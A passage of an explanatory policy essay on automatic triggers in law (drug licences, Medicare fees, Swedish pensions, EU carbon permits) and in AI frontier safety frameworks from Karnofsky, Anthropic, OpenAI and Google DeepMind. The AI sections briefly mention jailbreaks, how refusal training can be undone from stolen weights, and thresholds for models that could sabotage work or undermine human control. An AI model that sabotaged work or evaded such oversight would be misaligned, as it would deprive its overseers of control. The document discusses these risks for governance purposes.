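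In September 2023 the committee recommended against renewal, and confirmed its view in January 2024 after PTC appealed. In May the Commission declined to adopt the recommendation and asked the committee to reconsider it using all the available evidence, including data from a patient registry. The committee recommended against renewal again in June, and again on appeal in October. The Commission refused the renewal on 28 March 2025. By then Translarna had been on the European market for more than ten years on a licence that needed renewing every year.

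The argument over the registry went much as critics of adaptive pathways had predicted in 2016. PTC compared boys in the registry with similar untreated boys and found that those on Translarna kept walking for years longer. The committee gave more weight to the randomised trials. The Commission's request added another ten months, during which doctors could keep prescribing the drug. After the refusal, PTC said that individual countries could still supply it under other provisions of EU law.

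An expiry date puts little pressure on a regulator who can renew the licence each year and wait for one more study. The Translarna licence set a deadline for each trial but did not specify what would happen if the drug failed to help the boys walk further.

### The reform of December 2022

While the Makena case was still running, Congress changed the rules for accelerated approval. The FDA may now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug, and companies must report on their progress every six months, as RAPS explains. The FDA must set the trial's conditions, including a target completion date, by the time of approval. A company that doesn't pursue its trial diligently now breaks the law. The reform also set up a council inside the FDA to keep its decisions consistent. Medical Xpress (2024) reports that the agency thinks it can now withdraw an approval more quickly.

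The faster procedure drops the formal hearing that Makena's manufacturer used. The company still gets an explanation, a meeting with senior officials and a written appeal, and the public can comment. The FDA first used it on Pepaxto, a blood cancer drug, proposing withdrawal in July 2023 and completing it in February 2024. That took about seven months, compared with two and a half years for Makena. But Pepaxto was an easy test, because its manufacturer had stopped selling it in the United States in 2021.

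The evidence also seems to support requiring confirmatory trials to start early. Among cancer approvals that ended in withdrawal, Tibau and colleagues found a median delay of 3.8 years when the confirmatory trial was under way at approval and 7.3 years when it was not. But the comparison covered only 31 withdrawals, and the ranges overlapped considerably. Companies may also start trials earlier for the drugs they are most confident in. An apparent link between starting early and confirming the benefit disappeared when the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons they had made.

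The rule does not ensure that a trial under way at approval will finish quickly. Makena's trial was under way at approval but needed more than seven further years, because approval discouraged American patients from enrolling. This problem is much less likely to affect a trial that has recruited most of its patients before approval than one that has only just started recruiting. In draft guidance of January 2025, the FDA proposed to count a trial as under way if it had started to enrol patients, had a suitable target date, and was making enough progress to suggest that it would finish on time. How well this works will depend on how strictly officials interpret "enough progress".

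None of the research from 2025 can show whether the reform has worked. Tibau and colleagues included approvals only up to 2022, and Naci and colleagues only up to 2020. The inspector general's 2025 review examined how the FDA reached its decisions, and mainly recommended that the agency define which applications must go to the new council. If verdicts took the usual three to four years, about half of the drugs approved in 2023 would not have had one before late 2026.

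Withdrawals had also increased before Congress acted. In its 2022 report, HHS OIG found that half of the withdrawals since 1992 had come since January 2021, while FDA officials were publicly reviewing cancer drugs whose trials had failed. Most of the companies involved gave up their approvals without contesting the withdrawal. This supports Davis and colleagues' suspicion that regulators already had much of the power they needed, and makes it harder to credit the new law with any later improvement.

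### Why withdrawal is harder than approval

Patients taking an approved drug are known to their doctors and often represented by a campaign group, whereas people who might benefit from an unapproved drug usually don't know it. If a boy with Duchenne muscular dystrophy is taking Translarna and still walking at 13, his parents may reasonably believe the drug is the reason, and nobody can show them how he would have done without it. Withdrawal would mean stopping a treatment that seems to them to work, in a disease with few alternatives. Regulators sometimes compromise by letting existing patients continue, which is humane but makes it harder to explain why the drug isn't good enough for new patients.

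Approval also changes the company's incentives. Before approval, delay costs it sales, so it wants the trial finished. Once the drug is on the market, the company earns money during any delay, so it may profit from prolonging an argument it expects to lose. A fine would change its mind only if it exceeded those earnings, just as the heated town needed a high enough cost of breach. The company has also built factories, hired sales staff and told its investors what to expect. Doctors who recommended the drug and officials who approved it may find it awkward to admit they were wrong. Davis and colleagues note that the reputations of whole medical specialties can be at stake.

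All of this matters more because trials don't always give clear answers. In Makena's second trial, 11.0% of the women on the drug and 11.5% of those on placebo gave birth before 35 weeks. With 1,130 women in one group and 578 in the other, the margin of error on the difference is about plus or minus three points. The drug might have done anything from preventing three or four early births in every hundred pregnancies to causing two or three. A company has to resolve that kind of doubt in the drug's favour before approval, but once the drug is on the market, people can use the same doubt to argue for leaving it there until somebody runs another trial.

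Regulators could avoid much of this argument by writing the trigger into the licence, so that the licence lapses on a set date unless the trial has met its main target. This would sometimes remove a good drug. The FDA gave accelerated approval to gefitinib, a lung cancer treatment, in 2003, but the drug failed to prolong survival in a large trial the following year. In 2005 the FDA restricted it to patients who were already benefiting. Researchers had meanwhile found that it works well in tumours with certain mutations, which most patients in the trial did not have. In 2015 the FDA approved it again for patients whose tumours have those mutations.

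## Which automatic rules in law have held, and which were overridden?

If a drug's licence lapsed automatically when its trial failed, no official would need the courage to withdraw it. Legislators have written such triggers for doctors' fees, pensions and carbon permits, and the conditions for all three have since been met. The US Congress let its rule cut doctors' fees once, then blocked it for more than a decade. Sweden's parliament softened its pension rule a few months before the first cut was due. The European Union has withheld permits every year since 2019, though it has changed the rule's terms several times. The Bank of England's 2013 guidance on interest rates, by comparison, was only a published intention, and its condition was met much sooner than the Bank expected.

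### Doctors' fees in the United States

In 1997 Congress worried that Medicare's price list for doctors would not hold down total spending, so it added a formula (Hahn and Mulvey, 2012, *Medicare Physician Payment Updates and the Sustainable Growth Rate (SGR) System*). Each year officials compared what Medicare had spent on doctors' services with a target linked to national income. If spending was above the target, the formula cut every doctor's fees until Medicare had recovered the excess. To avoid disruption, the law limited the cut in any one year to 7%.

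The Congressional Research Service's *The Sustainable Growth Rate (SGR) and Medicare Physician Payments* (2015) reports that when spending first passed the target in 2002, Medicare cut fees by 4.8%, and that it never made another cut under the formula. Between 2003 and April 2014, Congress passed 17 laws overriding the formula for periods of one month to two years. Each law froze fees or raised them by up to 2.2%. One of them, passed in 2003, also created Medicare's 45% funding trigger.

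Postponing a cut made the next one larger. From 2006, each override required officials to calculate fees after it expired as if it had never happened. This kept down the override's official cost, because on paper the savings resumed as soon as it ended. If the formula calls for a 5% cut every year and Congress freezes fees for the first four years, the cut due in the fifth year is 23%. The cut due in January 2012 was 27.4%, and the one due a year later was 26.5%.

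Congress sometimes missed its own deadlines. In 2010 three overrides expired before the next one became law. Medicare does not pay electronic claims until two weeks after they arrive, so the first two gaps did no harm. The third lasted until 25 June, and Congress had to restore the fees retroactively.

The Senate voted 92 to 8 to repeal Medicare's payment formula in April 2015, just before a 21% cut was due, according to the American Medical Association's *Medicare payment formula bites the dust*. The association had lobbied for repeal for years. ENTtoday's *Medicare Reform Legislation Repeals SGR, Consolidates Incentive Programs* puts the cost of the whole law at $214 billion over ten years, of which Congress covered $73 billion with savings or new revenue. The law replaced the formula with fixed yearly updates, but Congress still stepped in at the last minute to prevent cuts. American Action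 Forum's *Weekly Checkup* describes a later year in which doctors faced a 2.8% cut unless Congress intervened, as in the five years before.

The formula may still have saved money, though nobody knows what Congress would have paid doctors without it. The increases that Congress legislated from 2003 to 2014 compounded to only about 9%, well below inflation. Doctors had to lobby every year just to keep their fees level, which made it harder to ask for a larger increase. This fits Kamin's view that a trigger mainly changes who has to build a coalition.

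### Sweden's pension brake

Swedish workers and their employers pay 16% of earnings into the main part of the state pension. The scheme credits each worker's account with the growth in average wages, but uses the money to pay people who have already retired. Its promises can therefore outgrow its income. Each year officials calculate a balance ratio:

balance ratio = (capitalised value of contributions + reserve funds) / pensions owed

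If the ratio falls below one, the yearly increase in pensions and workers' accounts shrinks by the shortfall until the scheme is back in balance. Any later surplus pays for faster increases until pensions have caught up. *Comments on automatic balancing mechanism in Swedish earnings related pension system* (Settergren, 2019) describes the mechanism as an attempt to manage the conflict between financial stability and "social stability".

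The two soon came into conflict. In 2008 the reserve funds, which held about 60% of their money in shares, lost 21.3%. Sundén (2009), in *The Swedish Pension System and the Economic Crisis*, gives the figures in billions of kronor:

(6,477 + 707) / 7,428 = 0.967

Pensions had risen by 4.5% in 2009 but were due to fall by 4.6% in January 2010. The shortfall accounted for 3.3 points of that cut, and slow wage growth for the rest. Officials published the ratio in March 2009, and the five parties behind the pension system began discussing a change almost immediately. They proposed valuing the reserve funds at their average over three years instead of their latest market price. This replaced the 707 in the calculation with 821 and raised the ratio to 0.983. Parliament passed the change in October.

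The table shows what officials projected in 2009 under each version, with the yearly changes compounded in the last column.

| | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | All three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule | −4.6% | −1.7% | +0.8% | −5.5% |
| Softened rule | −3.0% | −2.8% | −0.5% | −6.2% |

On these projections, the new rule spread out the loss but did not reduce it, and by 2012 pensioners would be slightly worse off than under the old one. Several government agencies had objected that averaging would make the ratio less accurate and prolong the effects of a temporary fall in share prices. The Center for Retirement Research (2011) also pointed out that a slower adjustment now means a larger one later, and it found another flaw that the change did not fix. Money that workers pay in while the brake is on misses part of the cut but can still earn the faster catch-up rate later, so workers can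 gain at the expense of retirees.

Sweden has kept the brake but continued to soften it. The social insurance code now provides for a "damped" balance ratio, which is included in the Swedish Pensions Agency's *Mathematical description of the balance ratio*. Parliament also decided to raise the earliest pension age from 61 to 63 and to link it to life expectancy from 2026. Settergren regards this as another way to stabilise the system, because it limits how much longer lives reduce pensions relative to wages. The balance ratio for 2022 was 1.0824, according to the agency's *Orange Report 2020*, so the brake stayed off despite the pandemic.

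### Carbon permits in the EU

Companies covered by the EU's emissions trading system must hold a permit for each tonne of greenhouse gas they emit. After the 2008 financial crisis they had far more permits than they needed, which kept the price low and gave them little reason to invest in cleaner equipment. In 2015 the EU created a reserve to take permits out of future auctions whenever the surplus passed 833 million. According to the European Commission, that threshold comes from the original rule, which withheld 12% of the surplus with a minimum of 100 million permits, since 100 million is 12% of 833 million.

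The Commission publishes the surplus of permits each spring, and governments auction fewer permits from September without a vote. The rule's first full year began with a surplus of nearly 1,655 million permits, and the rule withheld more than 397 million from auction, according to Enerdata's *EU ETS market stability reserve will withdraw 397 million allowances by 2020*. The surplus then fell to 1,385 million but rose to 1,579 million in 2020, during the pandemic. In response, the rule withheld about 379 million, according to the European Commission's *ETS Market Stability Reserve to reduce auction volume by over 378 million* (2021). By the end of 2025 the surplus was down to 1,023 million.

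Meanwhile, in 2018, before the reserve opened, lawmakers had made the rule stricter by doubling the share of the surplus withheld to 24% until 2023. Europex's *Market Stability Reserve* notes that they later extended the higher rate to 2030. At that rate, the reserve would take about 200 million permits if the surplus was just above 833 million and none if it was just below. The current version removes this jump by taking only the excess over 833 million when the surplus is between 833 million and 1,096 million. At 1,096 million, the excess is 263 million, which is also 24% of the surplus, so there is no new jump where the 24% rate takes over. A small counting error near 833 million now changes the amount withheld only slightly, which leaves companies less to dispute.

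In 2026 the EU agreed to weaken the rule that cancels surplus permits in its carbon market. Since 2023 the rule has permanently cancelled any permits in the reserve above 400 million, more than 3 billion so far. In April the Commission proposed ending the cancellations, after European leaders raised concerns about high energy prices. Parliament and the member governments agreed in October to keep them but raise the limit to 700 million, as The Brussels Times' *EU tightens carbon market rules but keeps controversial invalidation tool* reports. Parliament approved the deal on 24 November by 403 votes to 78, with 146 abstentions, according to Adnkronos' *Ets, l'Europarlamento cambia le regole del mercato della CO₂*. The governments still had to adopt it formally.

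The Czech government and several others had pressed for a revision because they thought the system burdened European industry. Respekt's *Europoslanci schválili úpravu systému povolenek ETS* quotes Ondřej Knotek, a Czech member of the European Parliament, calling the result a small cosmetic change. The revision left the 833 million trigger unchanged. During the negotiations, the European Commission's *Publication of the total number of allowances in circulation in 2025* (2026) applied the existing rule and ordered 190 million permits withheld over the 12 months from September.

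### The Bank of England's 7%

In August 2013 the Bank of England said it would not raise its interest rate from 0.5% at least until unemployment had fallen to 7%. It reserved the right to act sooner if its inflation forecast rose too far, if people stopped expecting low inflation, or if low rates endangered the financial system. Once unemployment reached 7%, the Bank would reconsider the rate but would not have to raise it.

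Unemployment was 7.8% at the time, and the Bank did not expect it to reach 7% until 2016. By January 2014 the official figure was already 7.1%. The Bank did not think the economy was ready for higher rates, and in February it replaced the single threshold with a broader judgement of how much spare capacity remained. Unemployment fell below 7% in the figures published that April, but the Bank did not raise rates until November 2017.

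The Bank kept its literal promise not to raise rates before unemployment reached 7%. Its mistake was to choose unemployment as the signpost. Employers were hiring quickly while output per worker barely grew, so the unemployment rate was a poor guide to whether the economy could bear higher interest rates. People who had borrowed expecting low interest rates until 2016 had relied on the Bank's forecast, which was not a promise. Officials running London's flood plan move the dates but keep the threshold heights, whereas the Bank, whose date was wrong by more than two years, also gave up its threshold.

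### The four rules compared

| Rule | Trigger | Prescribed action | Who could suspend it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare fees, 1997 | Spending above target | Cut every doctor's fees | Congress, with the president's signature | One cut of 4.8%, then 17 overrides and repeal in 2015 |
| Swedish pensions, 2001 | Balance ratio below 1 | Reduce the yearly increase in pensions and accounts | Parliament | Parliament softened the first cut from 4.6% to 3.0% |
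| EU permit reserve, 2015 | Surplus above 833 million | Withhold permits from auctions | Parliament and member governments, on a Commission proposal | The EU withheld permits every year from 2019, while amending the terms |
| Bank of England guidance, 2013 | Unemployment at 7% | Reconsider interest rates | The Bank | The Bank replaced the guidance just before unemployment fell below 7% |

The size of the loss only partly explains this pattern. Congress accepted a 4.8% cut in 2002, then blocked later ones while the law still limited them to 7%. Cuts exceeded 20% only after years of overrides, so they can't explain why the overrides began. Swedish politicians tolerated cuts of about the same size, rejecting one of 4.6% and accepting one of 3.0%. Suddenness probably mattered more than size in Sweden, where pensioners faced the 4.6% cut one year after a 4.5% rise. The EU's reserve avoids such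 shocks because it withholds permits that governments have not yet sold. Companies keep the permits they already own, though they may all pay more for new ones.

Doctors and Swedish pensioners could both see their loss on a payment and knew which rule had caused it. Doctors are a small, organised group that lobbied against the formula for years. Parliament came to the pensioners' aid within months, although they are a large and scattered group, so the size and organisation of the losing group doesn't help much to explain which rules were overridden. A household whose electricity costs more because the EU has withheld permits would have trouble working out how much of the bill is due to the reserve. Heavy industry can work it out, and its complaints helped bring about the changes of 2026.

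All three laws made action the default and required no fresh vote, so these features can't explain why the laws fared so differently. They do distinguish the laws from the drug licences, which usually continued until an official decided to end them. An override also needed the agreement of the House, the Senate and the president, which on Kamin's reasoning should have protected the Medicare formula well. But the power to block an override protects a rule only if someone who holds that power wants the rule to take effect, and hardly anyone in Washington wanted the Medicare formula to. In 2013 a House committee voted 51 to 0 to repeal it.

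The Medicare formula had few supporters, partly because of its design. A doctor who ordered fewer tests lost the fees for those tests but made almost no difference to national spending or to the next fee cut. The threat of a cut therefore gave individual doctors no reason to economise, and all the formula could do was cut their fees. By contrast, a company that expects EU carbon permits to become scarce has a reason to buy a cleaner furnace now. Once it has bought one, it stands to lose money if the EU issues many more permits, so it has a reason to defend the rule.

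The rules also differed in what happened after a delay. Medicare's missed cuts accumulated until carrying them out would have been reckless. The EU's reserve takes at most 24% of the existing surplus each year, however large the surplus has grown. Sweden's brake falls in between, since a smaller cut leaves a larger gap to close, but the brake spreads that gap over later years.

These differences in design explain the contrast between Medicare and the carbon market better than the number of losers does. But four cases can't confirm this, because they come from different countries, subjects and decades, and many other explanations would fit equally well. The 17 overrides aren't 17 independent tests either, because each one made the next more likely. Well-known cases also tend to be dramatic. The American trigger for longer unemployment benefits, for example, has operated for decades, but few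 people outside the field have heard of it.

The four cases show that Congress could override an automatic law for 12 years without repealing it, and that the EU could carry one out through a pandemic. They can't show how often triggers hold. Researchers would have to list every trigger that legislatures passed in some period, before looking at the results, and then count how often each condition was met. They would need to do the same for sunset clauses, the expiry dates that legislatures write into laws, where routine renewals may hide many failures, as they did with Translarna. Tibau and colleagues made this kind of count for cancer drugs. A count for laws would also need a separate category for softened rules, because different researchers could otherwise count Sweden's as a success or a failure.

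### Why legislatures can undo their own rules

A law usually has no more authority than a later law from the same legislature. If the two conflict, the later one prevails, and a clause in the earlier law forbidding its repeal makes little difference, because the legislature can repeal that clause too. If the invented council can delete its ban on summer amendments by an ordinary vote in June, it can change the reservoir trigger the same evening. The ban will hold only if the council needs someone else's consent to remove it, such as the county's.

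A constitution can provide this kind of protection by requiring a larger majority or a referendum for changes. EU law similarly restricts national governments. The Czech government could not suspend the permit reserve on its own, so it had to find allies, wait for a Commission proposal and then accept a compromise with Parliament. Parliament's final vote came nearly eight months after that proposal. An agreement between parties can also make a change politically riskier, even without legal force. Sweden's five parties had built the pension system together, and a government that rewrote it alone would have risked losing the others' support for the rest of the system.

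In the United States, budget rules led Congress to keep for years a formula for cutting Medicare fees that it had no intention of using. Official forecasters must assume that current law will continue, so they counted the cuts as future savings even though Congress kept cancelling them. Permanent repeal therefore looked very expensive and was hard to pass, while temporary overrides were fairly cheap. In July 2012 the forecasters estimated that freezing fees for ten years would cost $273 billion. By February 2013 slower growth in spending on doctors had brought the estimate down to $138 billion, and three congressional committees approved repeal bills that year.

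Sweden's pensioners had nine months' notice of their first cut, which gave them time to adjust their spending and gave parliament time to change the law. A rule that takes effect overnight, like the first town's hosepipe ban, leaves no time to change it first, but cutting somebody's pension that way would be harsh.

Making a rule harder to undo also makes its mistakes harder to correct. If Congress had been unable to override the Medicare formula, doctors would have faced repeated cuts for spending that none of them could control individually, and some would probably have stopped seeing Medicare patients. The choice was less clear for Sweden's parliament, because the original rule measured the scheme's finances more accurately than its replacement.

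## How do rules tied to AI capabilities work?

The trigger for Sweden's pension brake was a ratio that officials calculated from the scheme's accounts. Many AI rules depend instead on what a model can do, which someone has to test. The most informative tests may be too slow, expensive or dangerous to run.

Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), the Carnegie primer on the subject, explains how a rule tied to AI capabilities could work. Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and through her has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

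Karnofsky's rule needs a capability threshold, a test of whether a model is near it, a set of safeguards that must then be in place, and a consequence if they are missing. In his main example, the threshold is the ability to stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have that expertise, and very few of them would want to use it to kill. A model that gave everyone such an adviser could greatly increase how many people could carry out an attack. He sets the threshold at the point where a malicious person with moderate time and money, but no relevant expertise, would have a substantial chance of success with the model's help, such as more than 10%.

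Once a model reaches that point, the developer must keep users from getting such advice and terrorists from stealing the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Both conditions are hard to meet. Users keep finding "jailbreaks", patterns of dialogue that get a model to break its rules, and anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes it refuse. A developer that can't meet both conditions must not release the model or even keep it. In practice, this probably means pausing development when there are signs that the threshold is near.

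People who disagree about AI can still accept a rule like this, because those who expect dangerous models soon will expect it to require safeguards soon, while those who think such models are far off will expect it to require little more than tests. The agreement may break down when a model comes close to the threshold, because the two groups would then have to agree on what the tests showed.

### Testing for a capability

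Karnofsky describes several possible tests for the weapons example, from the most informative to the most practical.

| Test | What happens | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Full experiment | Novices try to make and release a weapon, some with the model's help and some without | Far too dangerous to run |
| Laboratory stand-in | Novices attempt harmless tasks of similar difficulty | Slow and expensive |
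| Human expert in the model's place | An expert advises novices by chat, and researchers turn the transcripts into questions for models | Gives no direct evidence about any particular model |
| Written questions | The model answers questions about chemistry and biology | Much easier than the real task |

Most tests in 2024 were of the last kind. They work well for weak models, since a model that can't answer the questions is unlikely to be a good adviser. But a model that answers them all might still be useless to a novice in a laboratory, so a high score is only weak evidence that a model is dangerous.

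Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, suggests that developers also work out "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could run within a year or so. For the weapons threshold, the model might have to guide an amateur through an entire safe task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that passed might still be harmless in the real world, but nobody would have a practical way to find out. Karnofsky thinks the developer should then assume that the model may well have the capability, and act accordingly. Designers can also use the limit eval to develop tests that are easier to run, by looking for something any model would need to be able to do before it could pass.

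Tests can underestimate or overestimate what a model can do. A model may do badly because testers gave it poor instructions or too few tools, and a real attacker might get better results. It may also do well because it memorised similar problems during training. Developers therefore need skilled testers who try to get the best performance from a model, and questions that have never appeared online. They can also leave a buffer by requiring safeguards when a model is near the threshold, as London's planners do when they set a deadline that falls before the flood walls are too low.

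### Which capabilities get a threshold?

Karnofsky looks for capabilities with a real chance of causing losses above $100 billion, or a substantial chance of causing losses above $10 billion. The safeguards must also be hard to provide, because a developer can adopt a quick and cheap safeguard as soon as the risk looks plausible. The threshold should be specific enough to guide a test, and the capability should be one that might arrive fairly soon.

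Fraud is an example of a serious risk that can fail these criteria. A model might help criminals defraud people on a large scale, but early cases would prompt banks to improve their defences, perhaps with the same technology, so the losses might never become catastrophic. Karnofsky similarly thinks that watching for harms and responding to them may work better when they build up through many small incidents.

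He lists six candidate thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons: one covers AI that helps amateurs, the other AI that helps moderately resourced state programmes. Two concern cyberattacks: a large improvement in what a moderately resourced state could do, and much faster discovery or use of serious software flaws. The last two are much cheaper professional persuasion and the automation of AI research. He offers the list as a sketch and expects further analysis to change it.

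AI companies differ in which risks they set thresholds for. All three of the main frameworks have thresholds for chemical or biological weapons and for AI research. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have one for cyberattacks, which are not a separate category among Anthropic's four. Google DeepMind covers harmful manipulation, which OpenAI left out when it revised its list in 2025. Each list shows which risks the company chose to govern with thresholds, so a risk missing from it may still be serious.

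### Anthropic's plans and recommendations

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, separates what the company plans to do from what it recommends for every leading developer. It describes the recommendations as more ambitious and says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
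|---|---|---|
| A model significantly helps people with basic technical training to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons | Keep safeguards at least as strong as the existing ones, including filters, vetting of exempt users and controls on theft | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| A model replaces the scarce specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend those safeguards to more uses, and advise policymakers on detection and response | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with much stronger security |
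| People rely heavily on AI systems that could plausibly commit sabotage and so make a later catastrophe more likely | Report on the systems' abilities and behaviour, how the company monitors them, and the risk | Make a strong argument that the systems will not do this |
| AI automates or dramatically speeds up research | Log and analyse all critical AI development, pursue ambitious security projects, test models' goals and safeguards, and publish the findings | Make a strong argument that covers hostile states, malicious insiders up to the chief executive, and the models themselves |

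If a model reaches one of these thresholds, the company's own plan applies. The recommendation becomes binding only in certain circumstances that depend on competitors. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, by contrast, allowed the company to deploy or store a model only if the model was far enough from the thresholds or had the required safeguards. It provided for interim measures while the company put those safeguards in place.

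The recommendations call for an argument instead of a list of controls. Anthropic says it can't yet specify which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough. Requiring an argument lets the company use better tests as researchers invent them, but it makes the rule harder to check, because people may disagree about the strength of an argument more than they would about the reading on a gauge.

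The threshold for automated research is the most precisely defined. Anthropic considers it met if models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second way to meet it is for AI progress to double in speed, with much of the increase plausibly coming from automating research and the trend seeming likely to lead to still faster progress. The company compares the pace with what it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.

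Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, developers use three times as much computation in a year and their algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. At twice that rate, the gain in one year would be 81-fold. Making researchers twice as productive would not necessarily double the rate, since they might still have to wait for computers to finish their experiments.

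Such a change would also shorten the warning that any buffer gives. Anthropic's first policy set a sixfold buffer in effective compute (training computation adjusted for better algorithms). If effective compute grows ninefold a year, it takes about ten months to grow sixfold, but at 81-fold a year it takes about five. In October 2024, Anthropic explained that its techniques could not confidently predict the buffer, and in the revised policy it asked for informal estimates instead.

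The threshold would not be met if AI were doing much of the research but a shortage of chips kept overall progress steady, although some people might expect the definition to cover that case. Anthropic reasons that the trend might then continue, whereas it wants to detect the start of a self-reinforcing acceleration. It concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Anthropic can declare this threshold met because it observes a doubling or because it expects one. Expectations matter because the evidence arrives late, as it does for sea-level rise. By the time faster progress is visible in new models, the research behind them is finished. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic used this provision in a stock-market filing on 10 November 2026, declaring the threshold met because of what it expected from future models. Outsiders can't easily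 check such a declaration because some of the forecasts are confidential.

### Who decides, and who can change the policy?

Anthropic's staff assess the risks in a report that the company publishes every three to six months. The chief executive and a designated employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development can continue. If their case depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models make the risk unavoidable, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve. The trust is a separate body whose members have no financial stake in the company.

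The policy requires an outside review if a report both covers a model that has passed the automated research threshold and leaves out information readers would need to judge the risk. Anthropic decides whether both conditions hold, although the trust can request a review at any time and must approve the reviewers. The reviewers see a nearly complete version of the report and publish their disagreements, but the company still makes the decision.

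Outside evaluators can disagree with a company even when both have the same data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic must publish each new version, with a record of what changed, no later than the day it takes effect, so the public may not learn of a change until that day. The invented council, by comparison, could not amend its reservoir rule in summer.

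### What happens when a rival is less careful?

Under Karnofsky's escape clause, a company keeps to its rule unless a less careful rival is about to overtake it. Anthropic's current policy instead makes delay the exception, and the company has promised to delay development in only two situations, both involving models that pass the automated research threshold.

One case is when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It must then make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, and delay until it can do so or no longer believes it has a significant lead. The other is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is about to, can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic must then match or exceed their precautions, and delay if necessary.

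The two approaches differ most when a company can't tell what its rivals are doing.

| What the company knows about its rivals | Karnofsky's rule with an escape clause | Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|
| None will soon have a comparable model | Provide the safeguards or delay | Make a strong safety argument or delay |
| All those that are close have strong safeguards | Provide the safeguards or delay | Match their precautions or delay |
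| A careless rival is close to overtaking it | May suspend the rule | No commitment to delay |
| It can't tell | Provide the safeguards or delay | Use its best judgement |

The last row may be the most common, because Anthropic expects it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. Under Karnofsky's version, the rule stays in force until the company can point to a careless rival, whereas Anthropic's promise takes effect only when the company has good evidence about everyone. Anthropic also says it would "strongly consider" a pause in other cases, which leaves it free to decide at the time.

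The company defends the change by arguing that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. That is a reasonable objection to an unconditional promise. But with a conditional promise, each company's caution depends on what it believes about the others, and they could all continue because each is unsure whether the rest would stop. Obstfeld's escape clause was similarly sensitive to expectations.

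Under a third commitment about rivals, Anthropic will make a serious effort to catch up if a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could introduce at similar or lower cost. It won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

Anthropic publishes a roadmap of goals for safeguards that do not yet exist, and describes these goals as public targets rather than hard commitments. One goal was to build an internal method that could find ways around its weapons filters at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays people for finding such flaws. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. Such goals can shorten the lead time for a safeguard because the company can do the difficult research before the safeguard is needed.

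### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks what models can do in biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model rated High could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. A model rated Critical could open up new routes, so OpenAI must also have safeguards during development. Safeguards during development matter because a company can use a powerful model internally for months, or have it stolen, without releasing it.

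OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company staff, reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. The company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. Proposed changes to the framework go through much the same steps. Here again, the company that built the model declares whether a trigger has been met.

OpenAI's clause on competitors is closer to Karnofsky's version. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks in the world have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and conclude that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also commits to keeping its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. It therefore has to explain itself when it uses the clause, which is a modest version of the penalty in Lohmann's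 model.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". They cover weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the acceleration of AI research. Its approach to models that might undermine human control is more exploratory. The company runs early-warning tests with an alert level set below the critical one, as New Zealand's councils use a signal before a trigger.

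For each critical level, Google DeepMind recommends how well to protect the model's weights, using a scale of five security levels from the research organisation RAND. Before the company releases a model that has reached a critical level, its staff must write a safety case, an argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk enough, and an internal governance body must accept it. Karnofsky noted that the 2024 version let the company choose safeguards case by case, and the safety case requirement still leaves much of that choice to the company.

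Google DeepMind recommends its safeguards for the whole industry, but says its own adoption of them may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. This is the vaguest of the three clauses because it doesn't specify how many developers must do so, or who would judge whether their safeguards were similar.

### Tiers in law

Legislators have mostly chosen triggers that are easier to measure than a capability. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The act uses computation as a stand-in for capability, presuming that a model meets this test if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it.

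Computation is a convenient trigger because a developer can calculate it before training a model, but can't test the model's abilities until it has been trained. For example, a hypothetical company using 10,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would do 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second in total. It could work out in advance that it would pass the act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations after about 29 days. This allows the act to require developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that they will reach it.

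The developer of such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, using evidence such as test results and the number of users. These provisions let officials correct the classification when computation overstates or understates a model's danger.

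The threshold also needs updating, because the most advanced models keep improving while it stays at 10²⁵. The Commission can change the number, or add other indicators, through a delegated act. The act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object within three months, which they can extend by another three. This process is much quicker than amending the law, but the Commission still has to decide to use it.

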